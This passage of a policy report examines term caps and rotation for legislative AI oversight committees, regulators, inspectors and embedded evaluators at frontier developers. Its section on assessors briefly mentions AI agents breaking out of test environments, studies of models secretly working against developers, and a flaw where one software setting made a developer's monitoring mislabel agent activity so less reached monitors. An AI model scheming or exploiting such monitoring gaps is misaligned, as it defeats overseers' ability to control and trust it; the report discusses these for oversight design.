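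By 1997 the committee unanimously wanted to end the cap, but an attempt to do so in the previous year's intelligence bill had not reached a vote. The Senate abolished the cap only after the 9/11 Commission recommended in 2004 that members serve indefinitely so they could build expertise.

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 445* (2004), as introduced on 1 October, only removed the limits on length of service. Eight days later, senators added several other reforms and approved it by 79 votes to 6. They cut the committee from seventeen members to fifteen, still far more than the seven or nine the commission had suggested. The Congressional Research Service's *S.Res. 445* notes that the changes took effect with the next Congress, in January 2005. Four senators about to reach the limit could therefore stay.

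The House has kept its cap on intelligence committee service. A member may serve in no more than four of any six successive Congresses, so someone who has served eight years in a row must sit out the next four. The chair and the senior minority member are exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2025).

This design is better than the Senate's original rule because it lets the two people who most need experience keep their posts and lets others return. But it also exempts the two people a developer would most want to win over.

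### How much experience the caps cost

Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011) compares the intelligence committees with two kinds of committee that had no limit on how long members could serve, by counting the members who served at least ten years between 1975 and 2008.

| Committee | Senate members with ten years or more | House members with ten years or more |
|---|---|---|
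| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |

An eight-year cap necessarily produces a gap on a ten-year measure, so these figures partly reflect the cap itself. Average experience is a fairer comparison. Milward found that between 1979 and 2004, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee averaged 4.5 years of service on the committee, compared with 7.7 years on the Foreign Relations Committee. By the late 1990s, the Foreign Relations average was around ten years, longer than Intelligence Committee members could normally serve.

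Zegart doubts that fear of capture explains why Congress kept the caps. Members of the armed services committees also work closely with the agencies they oversee, and Congress never capped their service. She thinks caps survive because they suit members who want to be re-elected. Intelligence work wins few votes, and members can't discuss most of it with constituents, so a cap gives them a respectable reason to move to a committee that helps them more with voters. She and Julie Quinn made a similar argument about electoral incentives in 2010.

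Unlike members of an intelligence committee, legislators on an AI committee may want to keep their seats for as long as they can, because voters and campaign donors are paying attention to AI. A cap would then restrain members instead of offering them a way out, so the argument that a cap helps prevent capture is stronger for an AI committee than for an intelligence committee.

### Whether oversight improved without the cap

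A senior Senate aide told Roll Call (*Hill Balks on 9/11 Panel Oversight Ideas*, 2005) that ending the cap was the only thing the Senate's leaders had done "that had any meaning". An essay published by the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, called the changes modest and argued that the committee still needed stronger powers and should not have to share its core work with other committees.

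Zegart saw little improvement by 2011. Nearly all of the more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff she interviewed thought oversight was bad and getting worse. She also found that between 1997 and 2007 the share of intelligence committee members who held top leadership posts in their chamber fell from 47% to 33% in the Senate and from 44% to 25% in the House. Removing the cap had evidently not made the Senate committee attractive to powerful senators. She blamed the committees' lack of both expertise and control over budgets.

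Her evidence came too early to settle the matter, because the change had given senators only a few extra years by then. Some of the most useful examples came later. Dianne Feinstein joined the committee in 2001 and became its chair in January 2009, when the old rule would have forced her out. She then led an investigation of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme that produced a report of more than 6,000 pages. Ron Wyden, who also joined in 2001, asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing in 2013 whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no, and leaked documents soon showed that this was false. Wyden knew what to ask because he had followed the secret programme for years.

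Long service did not make these senators equally sceptical of every agency. Feinstein publicly defended the National Security Agency's collection of phone records while her staff were investigating the CIA. Two prominent cases are also weak evidence about the average member, but the old rule would have removed two of the committee's most effective questioners unless the Senate had made exceptions.

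In a statistical analysis, Milward found that the Senate committee held more open hearings when more of its members were new, contrary to the usual view and her own expectation. Each ten-point rise in turnover went with about one extra open hearing per Congress. She suggested that new senators are curious and keen to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that many lose interest later.

Her result is weaker than it looks because two of her tables disagree about turnover in the Congress of 1985–86. One lists ten departures, which is 66.7% of a fifteen-member committee. The other gives turnover as 6.7%, almost certainly a misprint. The correlation between turnover and open hearings in the same Congress is 0.73 with the figures as printed (1 would be a perfect match). It drops to 0.47 if 6.7% is corrected to 66.7%, and with only fourteen Congresses to compare, that could be chance.

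Open hearings were also a small share of the committee's hearings. In 2001–02 it held 6 open hearings and 73 closed ones, and in 2003–04 it held 2 open and 108 closed. The total rose by 39%, while open hearings, the only ones Milward counted, fell by two-thirds.

Her account of the committee's chairs suggests that leadership mattered at least as much as experience. Daniel Inouye, the first chair, began with no experience on the committee and won wide respect. Dennis DeConcini had served eight years and had a reputation as a weak overseer. Attendance at hearings was as low as 7% under Barry Goldwater, who thought the committee should not exist, and as high as 93% under David Boren, though both led it under the same cap. A legislature worried about passive members should therefore look first at who chairs the committee.

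### What a cap adds to ordinary turnover

Members leave committees for many reasons, so a cap affects only those who would otherwise have stayed. Let *q* be the share of members who leave each year for ordinary reasons, such as losing an election, and let *T* be the cap in years. A new member serves the first year for certain, the second with probability 1 − *q*, the third with probability (1 − *q*)², and so on. Adding up the first *T* years gives the average length of service:

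(1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*)/*q*

If a fifth of the members leave each year, average service is 5 years with no cap, 4.2 years with an eight-year cap and 3.0 years with a four-year cap. The eight-year cap forces out only 17% of the people who join, but they are the most experienced members.

Turnover on the Senate Intelligence Committee was much lower than that. Milward counted 68 departures over thirteen Congresses, of which the cap caused 33, leaving 35 as ordinary turnover. The committee averaged about sixteen members, so roughly 17% of them left per Congress for ordinary reasons, or about 9% a year.

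When *q* is 0.17 per Congress, an eight-year cap (four Congresses) gives an average service of 3.1 Congresses, or 6.2 years, compared with 11.8 years without the cap. The formula also predicts that the cap would cause 47% of departures, close to the 49% in Milward's data.

The next table shows how different caps would affect an AI committee of eleven, assuming the same rate of ordinary turnover. The last column gives the number of members who have served at least four years, which is how long Graham thought it took to learn the basics.

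| Cap | Average service | Share of new members eventually forced out | Members with at least four years' service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 years | 0% | 7.6 |
| Twelve years | 7.9 years | 33% | 5.9 |
| Eight years | 6.2 years | 47% | 4.5 |
| Four years | 3.7 years | 69% | 0 |

A four-year cap would remove every member at about the time they had learned the subject. An eight-year cap would leave experienced members in the minority, and a twelve-year cap would keep them in a slight majority.

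These estimates assume that a cap does not change how quickly people leave for other reasons. If a cap makes members less committed, some will leave before they reach it, and the cap will do more harm than estimated.

A cap spreads knowledge among more legislators. Over 24 years, about 58 people would serve on a fifteen-member committee with an eight-year cap, compared with about 31 on one without a cap. Whether the extra 27 people are worth the lost experience depends on what members do after they leave. A former member who handles AI bills on another committee still uses what they learned, but one who moves to the agriculture committee may not.

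Turnover seems to have been higher on the House Intelligence Committee. Zegart found that most of its members served four years or less. If ordinary departures explain these short tenures, about 29% of members left each Congress. At that rate, an eight-year cap would reduce average service from 6.9 years to 5.1 and force out a quarter of those who join.

In the British House of Commons, general elections produce much of the turnover that a cap on service would. In 2008–09, the Commons replaced select committee members who held about 7% of all committee places. If the same share left each year, about 70% of members would remain at an election five years later. About half of all MPs did not return after the 2024 election, and about a quarter did not return after the 2019 election. Combining these figures gives an average yearly turnover of 12% to 19%.

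If 12% of members leave each year, an eight-year cap would cut average service from 8.3 years to 5.3. If 19% leave, it would cut the average from 5.3 years to 4.3. These estimates are rough, since an MP who wins re-election may still lose their place on a committee. But they suggest that a Commons committee on AI needs a way to keep its knowledge through an election more than it needs a cap.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

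The strongest historical argument for a cap comes from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which never had one. Congress created it in 1946 to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme and later promoted civilian nuclear power. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and two of its first members, Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, served for about three decades.

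The committee was unusually powerful, partly because its members knew so much. The law also required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later used for the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* describes the committee as largely bipartisan and says many people considered it one of the most powerful in Congress. The 9/11 Commission proposed a joint intelligence committee on the same model.

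Critics accused the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of promoting the industry it was supposed to oversee. In 1956 leading members backed a bill to make the government build demonstration power reactors. The next year the committee produced the Price-Anderson Act, which limited how much the industry would have to pay after an accident. By the 1970s Representative Chet Holifield was one of nuclear power's firmest defenders in Congress. The committee's double role, shaping nuclear policy while overseeing the Atomic Energy Commission, helped lead Congress to abolish the committee in 1977.

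Its defenders can cite the same 1957 law. The Atomic Energy Commission had allowed a company to start building a reactor near Detroit even though its own safety advisers doubted the evidence. Members of the joint committee found out and objected. They used the law to make the advisers a permanent body and to require that their reviews be published and that public hearings be held on reactor licences. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966. Members who knew less about reactors might not have understood why the advisers' doubts mattered.

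An eight-year cap would have removed Holifield and Price in the mid-1950s, but it might not have made the committee more critical. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, so new members would have faced the same conflict. Some committee members also represented states with large atomic facilities. In 1974 Congress split the commission into a regulator and a research agency, which addressed that conflict more directly than replacing legislators would have.

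This is another reason to keep subsidies, data centres and trade promotion out of the AI oversight committee's remit before considering limits on how long members serve. If the committee must also help the industry grow, the case for a limit is stronger, though still uncertain.

### Limits on serving in the whole legislature

Many studies of term limits concern a harsher rule that makes members leave the legislature altogether. In the early 1990s, 21 US states adopted such limits, although courts and legislators later removed some of them.

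In 2002 John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief surveyed legislators in all fifty states and received about 3,000 replies. They found that term limits had almost no effect on the kinds of people who won office. But legislators in states with term limits reported paying less attention to their districts and more to other concerns. These legislators also thought that governors and state agencies had gained influence, while committee chairs and majority party leaders had lost it.

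The shift away from districts could help or harm AI oversight. A legislator who worries less about a local data centre may question its owner more freely. But the R Street Institute (2019), a free-market think tank, argues that legislators who can't seek re-election care less about constituents' needs, and that many of those forced out would sell their experience and contacts as lobbyists.

In 1992 Michigan's voters limited state representatives to six years and senators to eight, and the first representatives had to leave in 1998. Marjorie Sarbaugh-Thompson and colleagues interviewed legislators before and after the limits took effect, and their *Legislators and Administrators* (2010) reports that monitoring state agencies became a lower priority. In 2022 voters replaced the limits with a total of twelve years in the legislature, which a member can serve entirely in one chamber.

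Both studies rely largely on legislators' own accounts of their behaviour and influence, so they measure the quality of oversight only indirectly. The effects they found are also probably larger than those of a cap on one committee. Once Michigan's limits were fully in force, nobody in the lower house, including its leaders, had more than six years' experience there. A senator who leaves an AI committee after eight years remains in the Senate and can still answer a successor's questions and vote on the committee's bills. Michigan's experience is therefore evidence mainly against very short caps on committees whose former members soon leave the legislature.

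### Capping the chair's term

A legislature could cap only the chair's term, so that no one controls the agenda for too long and the committee still keeps its experienced members. House Republicans limit their committee chairs to three consecutive terms, or six years, including any time as the senior minority member.

Some chairs leave Congress when they lose the post, even though the committee had hoped to keep them as ordinary members. An article in Just Security, an online national security journal, cites Molly Reynolds of the Brookings Institution, who argues that term limits for committee leaders may make senior members retire sooner and take years of oversight experience with them.

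On an AI committee, limiting the chair to six years would still do less harm than limiting every member to eight, because it could drive out only one person at a time. The chair also has the most power to drop an inquiry that a developer dislikes. Former chairs would have a reason to stay if the founding rules let them lead inquiries or head subcommittees.

A twelve-year cap is a reasonable compromise for ordinary committee members in Congress. It would prevent careers as long as Holifield's and still leave a small majority of members with enough experience. None of the studies shows that any cap reduces capture, so rules on shareholdings, jobs and campaign money deserve more effort than the exact number of years. A committee that starts in January 2027 would not lose anyone to this cap until 2039, but the rule will be easier to agree on before anyone has a seat.

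### Handing over to new members

Most of the damage in 1985 came from so many people leaving at once. An AI committee can avoid this by having its founding members draw lots for caps of different lengths. On a committee of eleven, three founding members could have a cap of eight years, four a cap of ten and four a cap of twelve, while everyone who joined later would have a cap of twelve. No more than four members could then reach their cap at the start of any Congress.

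Staggered terms do not help if an election removes several members at once. In Congress, new members usually join in January as the old ones leave, so there is no overlap. A member who leaves the committee but stays in the chamber could remain as a non-voting adviser for six months, attend closed sessions and introduce the successor to former witnesses. The adviser should stay subject to the committee's confidentiality and conflict rules.

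Deputies can learn the work before they have to lead it. House Democrats reserve the vice-chair's post on each committee for someone with fewer than five terms there, and limit each vice-chair to one term, to give junior members experience of how the committee runs. An AI committee could similarly pair the lead member for each developer with a newer colleague who reads the same reports and takes over when the lead leaves.

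Every lead member should also keep a written file that a successor could use without having to speak to them. It should list what the developer has promised and by when, which documents the committee has read, which questions remain unanswered and which suspicions the committee could not prove. Those suspicions are the easiest to lose because they don't appear in published reports. Staff should store confidential parts separately so that the rest stays easy to consult.

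Permanent staff can keep these files and explain them, although staff leave too. A new member should not learn the whole history from the analyst who wrote most of it. In the first month, the member could read the file, question a former member who disagreed with its conclusions, and meet separately with the developer and one of its critics. The member should then write down which of the committee's past judgements seem doubtful, before getting used to them.

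## Rotating regulators, inspectors and embedded assessors

The commissioners who run a regulator mostly have to resist pressure from the politicians who appoint them, so long service tends to protect their independence. Long service can weaken the independence of inspectors and of outside assessors who work inside a developer, because they are more likely to grow close to the company's staff.

### Staggered terms for commissioners

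Staggered terms stop a new government from replacing a whole commission at once. If a commission has *n* seats with *T*-year terms that end at even intervals, a president who serves *P* years fills *Pn*/*T* seats through expiry alone.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five seats with five-year terms, so one term ends each year and a president fills four seats in a four-year term. The board of the Federal Reserve has seven seats with 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years and a president fills two seats in the same period.

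| Seats | Term | Seats a four-year president fills | Longest wait for a majority of new members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 years | 4 | 3 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 2 | 6 years |
| 7 | 7 years | 4 | 4 years |
| 7 | 14 years | 2 | 8 years |

These figures leave out resignations, and few Federal Reserve governors serve close to fourteen years. If a tenth of the members of a seven-seat board left early each year, the president would get 2.8 extra vacancies in four years, more than the timetable provides.

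Very long terms are a particular problem in AI because the field can change so much during one. A commissioner appointed for fourteen years in 2012 would have taken office a decade before ChatGPT came out and would only now be leaving. A five-member AI commission could use non-renewable eight-year terms, which would give a president two or three seats to fill in each four-year term.

Many American commissions also have a party-balance rule. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), no more than three of the five commissioners may belong to one party (Smith, *Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026). But the rule doesn't guarantee the minority party any seats. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both of the FTC's Democrats without giving a cause, according to the ABA Journal, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The FTC could continue with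 only Republicans and still obey the party limit. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump also dismissed Democratic members of other agencies, which deal with matters such as workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two dismissed FTC commissioners, sued, and a federal judge reinstated her under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that protected commissioners from dismissal without cause. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

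The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The FTC issues binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies in federal court. The Court treats all three as executive powers and holds that the president must be free to dismiss the commissioners who exercise them.

A regulator with real power over frontier developers would do the same things, so in the United States a fixed term now limits how long a commissioner may serve but probably doesn't stop the president from removing them sooner. A new president could dismiss every member of an AI commission with staggered terms on the first day, though the Senate would normally still have to confirm their successors.

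The Court dealt with the Federal Reserve separately, in *Trump v. Cook*. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Texas Standard describes it more narrowly, as a 5–4 ruling that lets Lisa Cook, a governor, keep her job until the lower courts finish with her case. Either way, an AI regulator created in 2027 would have no such tradition. The Court did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", whom agency heads appoint and supervise. Some senior officials at an AI regulator could be inferior officers.

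Congress has more freedom with bodies that work for it. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". For example, the head of GAO, Congress's audit agency, serves a single 15-year term. A similar office could test models and tell Congress what it found, but it couldn't fine a developer or block a release.

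For commissions that do have such powers, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could set a quorum or require more than a simple majority to approve an action. On a five-member commission with no more than three members from one party, a four-vote rule would force the majority to persuade at least one other member. But a president could then block the commission from approving anything by dismissing two members and leaving their seats empty.

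Being unable to act is a serious weakness in a body that may have to stop a dangerous model within hours. The law could let the chair issue a short-term emergency order alone and require four votes only to extend it. Congress could also write developers' most important duties, such as reporting incidents, into the statute, so that they would apply even when the commission couldn't act.

When Congress decides how much power to grant, it should assume that a president will control that power. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that taking the power back would probably require enough votes to override a veto.

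None of this binds other countries. If the British Parliament creates the regulator that the Commons business committee proposes, it could give the members fixed, staggered terms and let ministers dismiss them only for listed reasons such as misconduct.

### Inspectors who work on site

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). They walk through the plant, watch tests and maintenance, read the operators' logs and call in specialists when needed. NRC policy has long limited a posting at one plant to seven years. An inspector who then moves to another plant keeps their general knowledge of reactors, so the agency loses only the knowledge specific to the first plant.

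Having two inspectors also makes handovers easier. If they arrive three and a half years apart and each stays for seven, one of them always has at least three and a half years' experience of the plant, whereas if they arrive together, the plant gets two newcomers at once every seven years.

Inspectors who work at a site every day can still miss a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the site.

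Seven years is probably too long to spend inspecting one AI developer. Someone who began inspecting OpenAI seven years ago would have started with GPT-2, a model that struggled to write a coherent page. Little of what they learned then about the company's systems would help them investigate agents that break out of a test environment.

Very short postings waste effort. If an inspector needs six months to learn a developer's systems, learning takes up half of a one-year posting, a sixth of a three-year posting and a fourteenth of a seven-year posting. Most of the gain comes from extending the posting from one year to three, so three years is a reasonable starting point.

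### What bank examinations show

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners on site continuously at American banks with more than $500 billion in assets. It generally rotates the examiner in charge after about five years.

Rotating inspectors after five years may be too late to prevent capture. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised banks. A manager there told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that regulators should check inspectors' judgement from the start instead of relying on their departure years later.

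*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, is the most informative study of who examines a bank, and it compares agencies rather than individual examiners. A state regulator and a federal one take turns examining many state-chartered American banks. They follow a preset timetable, so a bank can't pick the gentler regulator in a bad year. The study uses this alternation to compare the ratings each regulator gave the same banks.

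Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners, downgrading banks about twice as often. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examination. More banks failed in states where regulators were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

The preset timetable makes this finding convincing because it rules out the explanation that strict regulators supervise worse banks. The researchers linked the leniency mainly to the weight that state regulators gave to local economic conditions, and partly to differences in resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Replacing one state examiner with another would have changed little, since the successor would have had the same priorities and budget.

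This is an argument for having a second institution occasionally examine the same AI developer, on dates the developer can't influence. The comparison with banking is limited, because bank examiners share a rating scale. Two AI examiners might disagree only because they ran different tests, so they would need to repeat at least some of each other's work before anyone could tell which was stricter.

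### Changing the audit partner or the audit firm

Financial auditors resemble AI assessors in that the company they check usually chooses and pays them. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must step down after five years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. The European Union also makes listed companies change firms, normally after ten years, although member states may allow longer.

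*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) studied China, where partners also had to rotate after five years. It used data on companies' earnings before and after the audit for 2006–2010, which showed when an auditor had made a company correct its figures. Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A new partner may notice things the old one had stopped questioning, and a departing partner has reason to be careful when a colleague is about to take over the files.

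Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) found much less benefit in the United States. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* uses records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies, to follow a large number of companies through their audit partners' terms. On average, audit quality didn't decline as partners stayed longer, and there was little sign that new partners brought a fresh look after the five-year change. Audit hours fell and fees rose over a partner's term. The pattern suggested that audit firms worked to keep planned handovers smooth. Unplanned partner changes and switches between audit firms were more disruptive and more likely to affect quality.

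The two studies don't directly contradict each other. American researchers usually can't see corrections made before publication, which are a sensitive measure, so the American study could have missed a small improvement. The benefit may also be larger where auditors face fewer other checks. Together, the studies suggest that changing the person does little harm if the firm prepares for it, and sometimes helps.

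Changing the whole firm is more disruptive. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms after nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran and colleagues, 2015) found that incoming firms worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year, and that audit quality was lower in the first three years than later.

Changing firms would probably disrupt AI assessment more than it disrupts accounting. Accountants follow common standards and can read their predecessor's files without much trouble. An AI assessor may have built tests around one developer's software, and a successor could spend months working out what those tests measured.

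### Embedded assessors at frontier developers

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such assessors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access.

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It also gave up the right to block METR's reports, although it can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information such as customer data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

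On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Four months is long enough for a serious study, but Apollo's team would have to leave at about the time it came to know the company well.

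Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle in advance. Their answers are fairly demanding:

| Question | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| What to examine | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what those agents can do, and whether models pursue unintended goals |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
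| How long to stay | Continuously |
| When to investigate further | After serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What to publish | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where to take serious concerns | A senior safety official, then the board, and eventually a government body |

Developers change their internal systems all the time, so a conclusion from March may no longer hold in June. This is the case for keeping assessors continuously present, but Charnock and colleagues concede that working closely with a developer for a long time can threaten an assessor's independence. They consider rotating assessors between reviews, and suggest that the assessors' colleagues outside the developer periodically check the findings. Outside review is more practical for now, because it provides a second opinion without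 removing anyone who knows the systems.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluation on the companies' terms leaves the system open to capture and narrows its purpose to what suits developers. Rotation can't fix this because a new assessor would work under the same agreement, so legislators would have to set the terms themselves.

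### Who could take over from an assessor

Few people are available to replace assessors who rotate out. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes developers turning to a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits. If six developers each hosted a team of six assessors, and each assessor stayed for three years, the field would have to find twelve new people a year for these posts alone, while developers tried to hire the same people at much higher pay.

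It is uncertain how long a newcomer would take to learn one developer's systems, but a skilled person can do useful work within weeks, at least on one narrow system. In March 2026 a single METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how it monitors its AI agents, and found several flaws that the company didn't know about. One was that changing a single software setting made the system mislabel agents' activity, so that much less of it was likely to reach the monitors. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

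Broader questions take longer to answer. When METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach, they planned two days on site but needed six, partly because they had to clarify how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing. They still could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. An assessor who already knew OpenAI's data and had permission to use its systems could have started sooner.

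Some of an assessor's knowledge depends on trust and is hard to pass on to a successor. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an assessor they have just met. The departing assessor should introduce the successor to employees who agree to it, and should keep the names of confidential sources out of the general files.

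A team of six can change gradually if two members leave each year after three years' service, so that four experienced people remain at every handover. A departing member could overlap with a replacement for a month, which adds less than 3% to the cost of a three-year posting. To start the cycle, pairs of founding members would need postings of one, two and three years.

### Whether to change the organisation

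Rotating staff doesn't remove a conflict of interest that belongs to their organisation. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could send a new team every month and still have a reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

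Regularly changing the assessing organisation can weaken oversight if the developer picks the successor, because each change lets the company choose a more lenient assessor without having to explain why the last one left. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the next organisation from an approved list.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create such a list but let developers choose from it. Each very large developer would have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation". The organisation would report on the developer's safety practices at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held. It would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

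Kalkar and colleagues describe the six-monthly assessments as a duty for large developers, but the bill would require them only of a separate, higher tier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the threshold for that tier at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Developers in the tier below would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans.

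The bill's provisions on verification don't limit how long an organisation or a lead assessor may serve one developer, and they don't require a cooling-off period. They leave conflict-of-interest rules to the new Under Secretary of Commerce who would issue the licences. But a named lead assessor would have to sign every report, so Congress could easily add a limit. At two reports a year, a three-year limit would let one person sign six reports.

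LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could add a limit then.

Requiring developers to change assessment organisations on a fixed date would be premature. If the few available organisations use similar methods, rotating between them may reveal little. Suppose each misses 40% of serious flaws. If their mistakes were unrelated, adding a second organisation would reduce the share missed to 16%. But if their shared methods cannot detect 30% of serious flaws, a second organisation would reduce the share only to about 31%, even if their other mistakes were unrelated. Better tests, or an organisation with a different approach, would help more than another organisation using the same methods.

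Organisations may also go easy on one another. An assessor has a reason to be thorough if it expects a competitor to take over its work next year, as the Chinese audit study suggests. But with only four or five assessors, that competitor may soon hand over a developer in return, and neither gains much by exposing the other's mistakes.

The three main options have different effects:

| Option | What it can correct | What it leaves unchanged | Main cost |
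|---|---|---|---|
| Change the assessor | Personal loyalty and individual oversights | The organisation's methods and its income from the developer | Weeks or months of learning |
| Change the organisation | Dependence on one contract, and some faults in method | Methods that all the organisations share | The whole team's knowledge |
| Have a second organisation recheck some findings | Faults in method | Who chooses and pays the main assessor | More demand on scarce specialists |

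For the next few years, the best approach is probably to rotate individual assessors every three years and have a second organisation recheck a sample of the main organisation's findings each year. A regulator should choose the sample and the second organisation. Compulsory rotation of organisations can wait until enough are qualified to give the regulator a real choice.

Regulators should look into any unplanned change of assessor straight away. American listed companies must disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the outgoing one. AI developers should have to do the same when they change assessors, and the departing assessor should be able to give the regulator its own account.

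Assessors also need oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The paper also proposes standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and joint teams from several organisations when no single one has all the skills.

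Such a supervisor could order a change of assessor when it found poor work, which would be more precise than replacing all assessors, good and bad, on a fixed date. It should also record who assessed each developer, for how long and with what results. Gipper and colleagues could study partner rotation in the United States only because the PCAOB had collected such data. Under the FRONTIER Act, GAO would report each year on how many verification organisations existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were, which would help Congress decide when compulsory rotation was practical.

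### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for a company and overseeing it, in either order. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Senior auditors face a similar one-year restriction on taking top financial jobs at a client.

The usual argument for these limits is that people go easy on a future employer, but the evidence is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues, cited above, found no support for this explanation among state bank examiners. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. The results mostly fit the opposite idea, that lawyers enforce more aggressively to show their skills to future employers, although lawyers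 based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

These findings may not carry over to AI assessors. A lawyer who leaves the commission can work for hundreds of law firms, many of which want someone with a reputation for winning. An assessor who studies how frontier models behave can work for only a handful of frontier developers, and may have spent three years in the offices of one of them. A modest limit is therefore sensible even without proof that it works.

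The limit's cost depends mainly on which employers it covers. Charnock and colleagues suggest a gap before assessors join a developer's competitors, to protect trade secrets. Combined with a ban on joining the assessed developer, this would prevent the assessor from working at any frontier developer during the gap. Suppose, using the earlier salary figures, that an assessor earns $195,000 and could earn $400,000 at a developer. A one-year gap would cost the assessor $205,000 if they kept earning $195,000 elsewhere, or about $68,000 for each year of a three-year posting. If they couldn't find other work, it would cost $400,000.

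Assessment organisations can avoid most of the extra loss by keeping people on for that year to review the findings of colleagues embedded at other developers. This would also supply the outside reviewers that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The assessor would still earn less than a developer would pay, so some good candidates would refuse the job. For assessors who saw only a narrow part of a developer's work, the ban on joining competitors could be shorter, or a confidentiality agreement could replace it.

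Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods before people from industry become auditors. The one-year wait and the sale of shares proposed for committee staff would suit assessors too, and nobody should ever assess a system they helped to build. Charnock and colleagues warn that excluding everyone with past ties to a frontier developer would be impractical, because so few people have the skills.

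Sending a developer's former employee to a competitor instead avoids having them assess their old employer, but the host may fear that its secrets will reach the assessor's old colleagues. The host should be able to object to a particular person by giving the regulator written reasons, but it shouldn't choose the replacement.

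## Checking whether the committee works

A legislature needs a year or two to find out whether it has given a committee the right seats, staff and terms, and it can do so only if somebody has kept useful records from the first meeting.

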